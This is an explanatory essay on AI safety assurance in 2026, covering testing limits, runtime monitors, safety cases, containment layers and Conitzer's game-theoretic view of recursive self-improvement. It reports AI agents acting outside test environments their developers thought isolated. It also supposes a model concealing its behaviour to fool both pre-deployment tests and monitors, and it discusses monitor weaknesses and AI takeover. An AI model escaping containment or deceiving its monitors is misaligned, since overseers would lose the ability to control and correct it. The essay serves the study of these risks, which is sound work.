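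Tests are less able to rule out rare failures. If a model makes 10,000 independent decisions in tests and none is harmful, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of harmful decisions is below about 3 in 10,000. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so a rate just under that limit would mean about 300,000 harmful decisions in a month.

Anthropic therefore also checks its agents while they work. Mint reports that a monitor examines every action before it happens, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a person. We can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones the monitor misses.

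Thresholds have a different weakness, because people may disagree about whether a company has crossed one. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A rule that took effect at twice the old rate would apply under only some of these analyses.

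### A safety case compared with a proof

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring laboratories to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for a "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based" argument about risk. OpenAI presents this as a goal and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

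A safety case does some of the work of a proof, but in a different way:

| | Machine-checked proof | Safety case for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The program meets an exact specification | The risk is acceptably low |
| Starting point | Axioms and stated assumptions | Test results, records of past incidents, descriptions of safeguards |
| Reasoning | Fixed rules, which leave no doubt about any step | Argument and statistics, which leave some doubt |
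| Checker | A program, which can be short | People, who may disagree |
| Coverage | Every case that the assumptions allow | Cases like those tested, and others by judgement |
| After more training | A new proof, unless an invariant covers the change | New evidence about the changed model |
| Ways to fail | A false assumption or a bad specification | Either of these, or a weak argument |

A safety case can address questions nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether a model is honest enough to use. But a poor safety case may look convincing, whereas a proof checker would reject a proof with a serious gap. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed to provide much evidence.

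Proofs and safety cases both depend on assumptions about the world outside the model, such as that a test environment is isolated, and these assumptions can be false. In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside environments that their developers had believed were isolated.

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and from there to public use. Models have no live internet access during training, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the system to test whether it can contain them.

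If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in a hundred, and they fail independently, only one in a million gets past all three. But a model that conceals what it is doing could mislead both the tests before deployment and the monitor afterwards. The failures would then not be independent, and an estimate of one in a million would be far too low.

### "Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?"

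Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that nobody can answer that question yet, because people lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

In a small first experiment, Conitzer asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further instructions, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that built it. Conitzer takes this as evidence that AI can already carry out many of the steps, but not that it can invent radically new methods.

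In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Some of the proposed conditions were modest, such as reducing vulnerabilities in computer systems. Another was to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind, and he distinguishes three levels:

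1. The AI is a much stronger version of today's, and stays mostly within computers.
2. It acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. It understands the world in ways that people cannot follow, so they can't give it useful feedback.

Better computer security would help at the first level but very little at the third. Conitzer does not know how anyone could show which level to expect. He also does not think that handing AI safety research over to AI would solve the problem. If people handed over all of it, building the automated researcher would be the last safety work they did themselves, and they would have to get it right without understanding what might go wrong.

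His argument also suggests that a formal model might not keep self-improving software bounded. An invariant or specification limits a program only through concepts its designers already have, so an AI at the third level might do harm that no existing specification describes.

Some people compare the decision to start recursive self-improvement to the prisoner's dilemma, and Conitzer tests this comparison with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to start. A player gains 1 by starting, and each process that starts does expected damage r to each player. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one does, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r.

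Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so a player gains by starting whenever r is below 1. If both start, each player's result changes by 1 − 2r, which leaves both worse off than if neither had started when r is above ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1. Both players gain by starting if r is below ½, and even a selfish player loses by starting if r is above 1.

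This assumes that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. But perhaps such processes either always end in disaster or never do, so that a second one adds no risk. If both players start, each then gets 1 − r. Take r = 1.5:

| | Other player starts | Other player does not start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| You do not start | −1.5 | 0 |

Now you do better by starting if the other player starts, since the risk is there anyway, and by holding back if they hold back. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles only because the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. An agreement is easier to keep here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither player gains by breaking it. But each has to believe that the other will keep it, and Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than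 a missile silo.

The best reply to Conitzer is probably that a laboratory can take the next step safely without foreseeing where the process will end. OpenAI's staged reviews follow this approach. A laboratory trains one model, studies it under restrictions, and goes further only if the evidence is good enough. GPT-6.1 Astra failed such a check. Anthropic adds that other parts of the world would slow the effects of even full recursive self-improvement. For example, even a more intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. A company that stopped alone might also just let less careful ones catch up.

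The reply is convincing as long as each step is small, tests reveal a bad step before it does lasting harm, and people have time to respond. These conditions held at least partly in 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so people still set much of the pace. The conditions would be much harder to meet if models chose the goals, carried out the training and judged the results themselves. Slow drug trials would not help, because they delay what an AI can achieve in medicine, not what it can do to computer systems. Conitzer also notes that laboratories may never face a single decision to start, because they can automate one task after another. People would have to create that decision by agreeing on a clear red line in advance.
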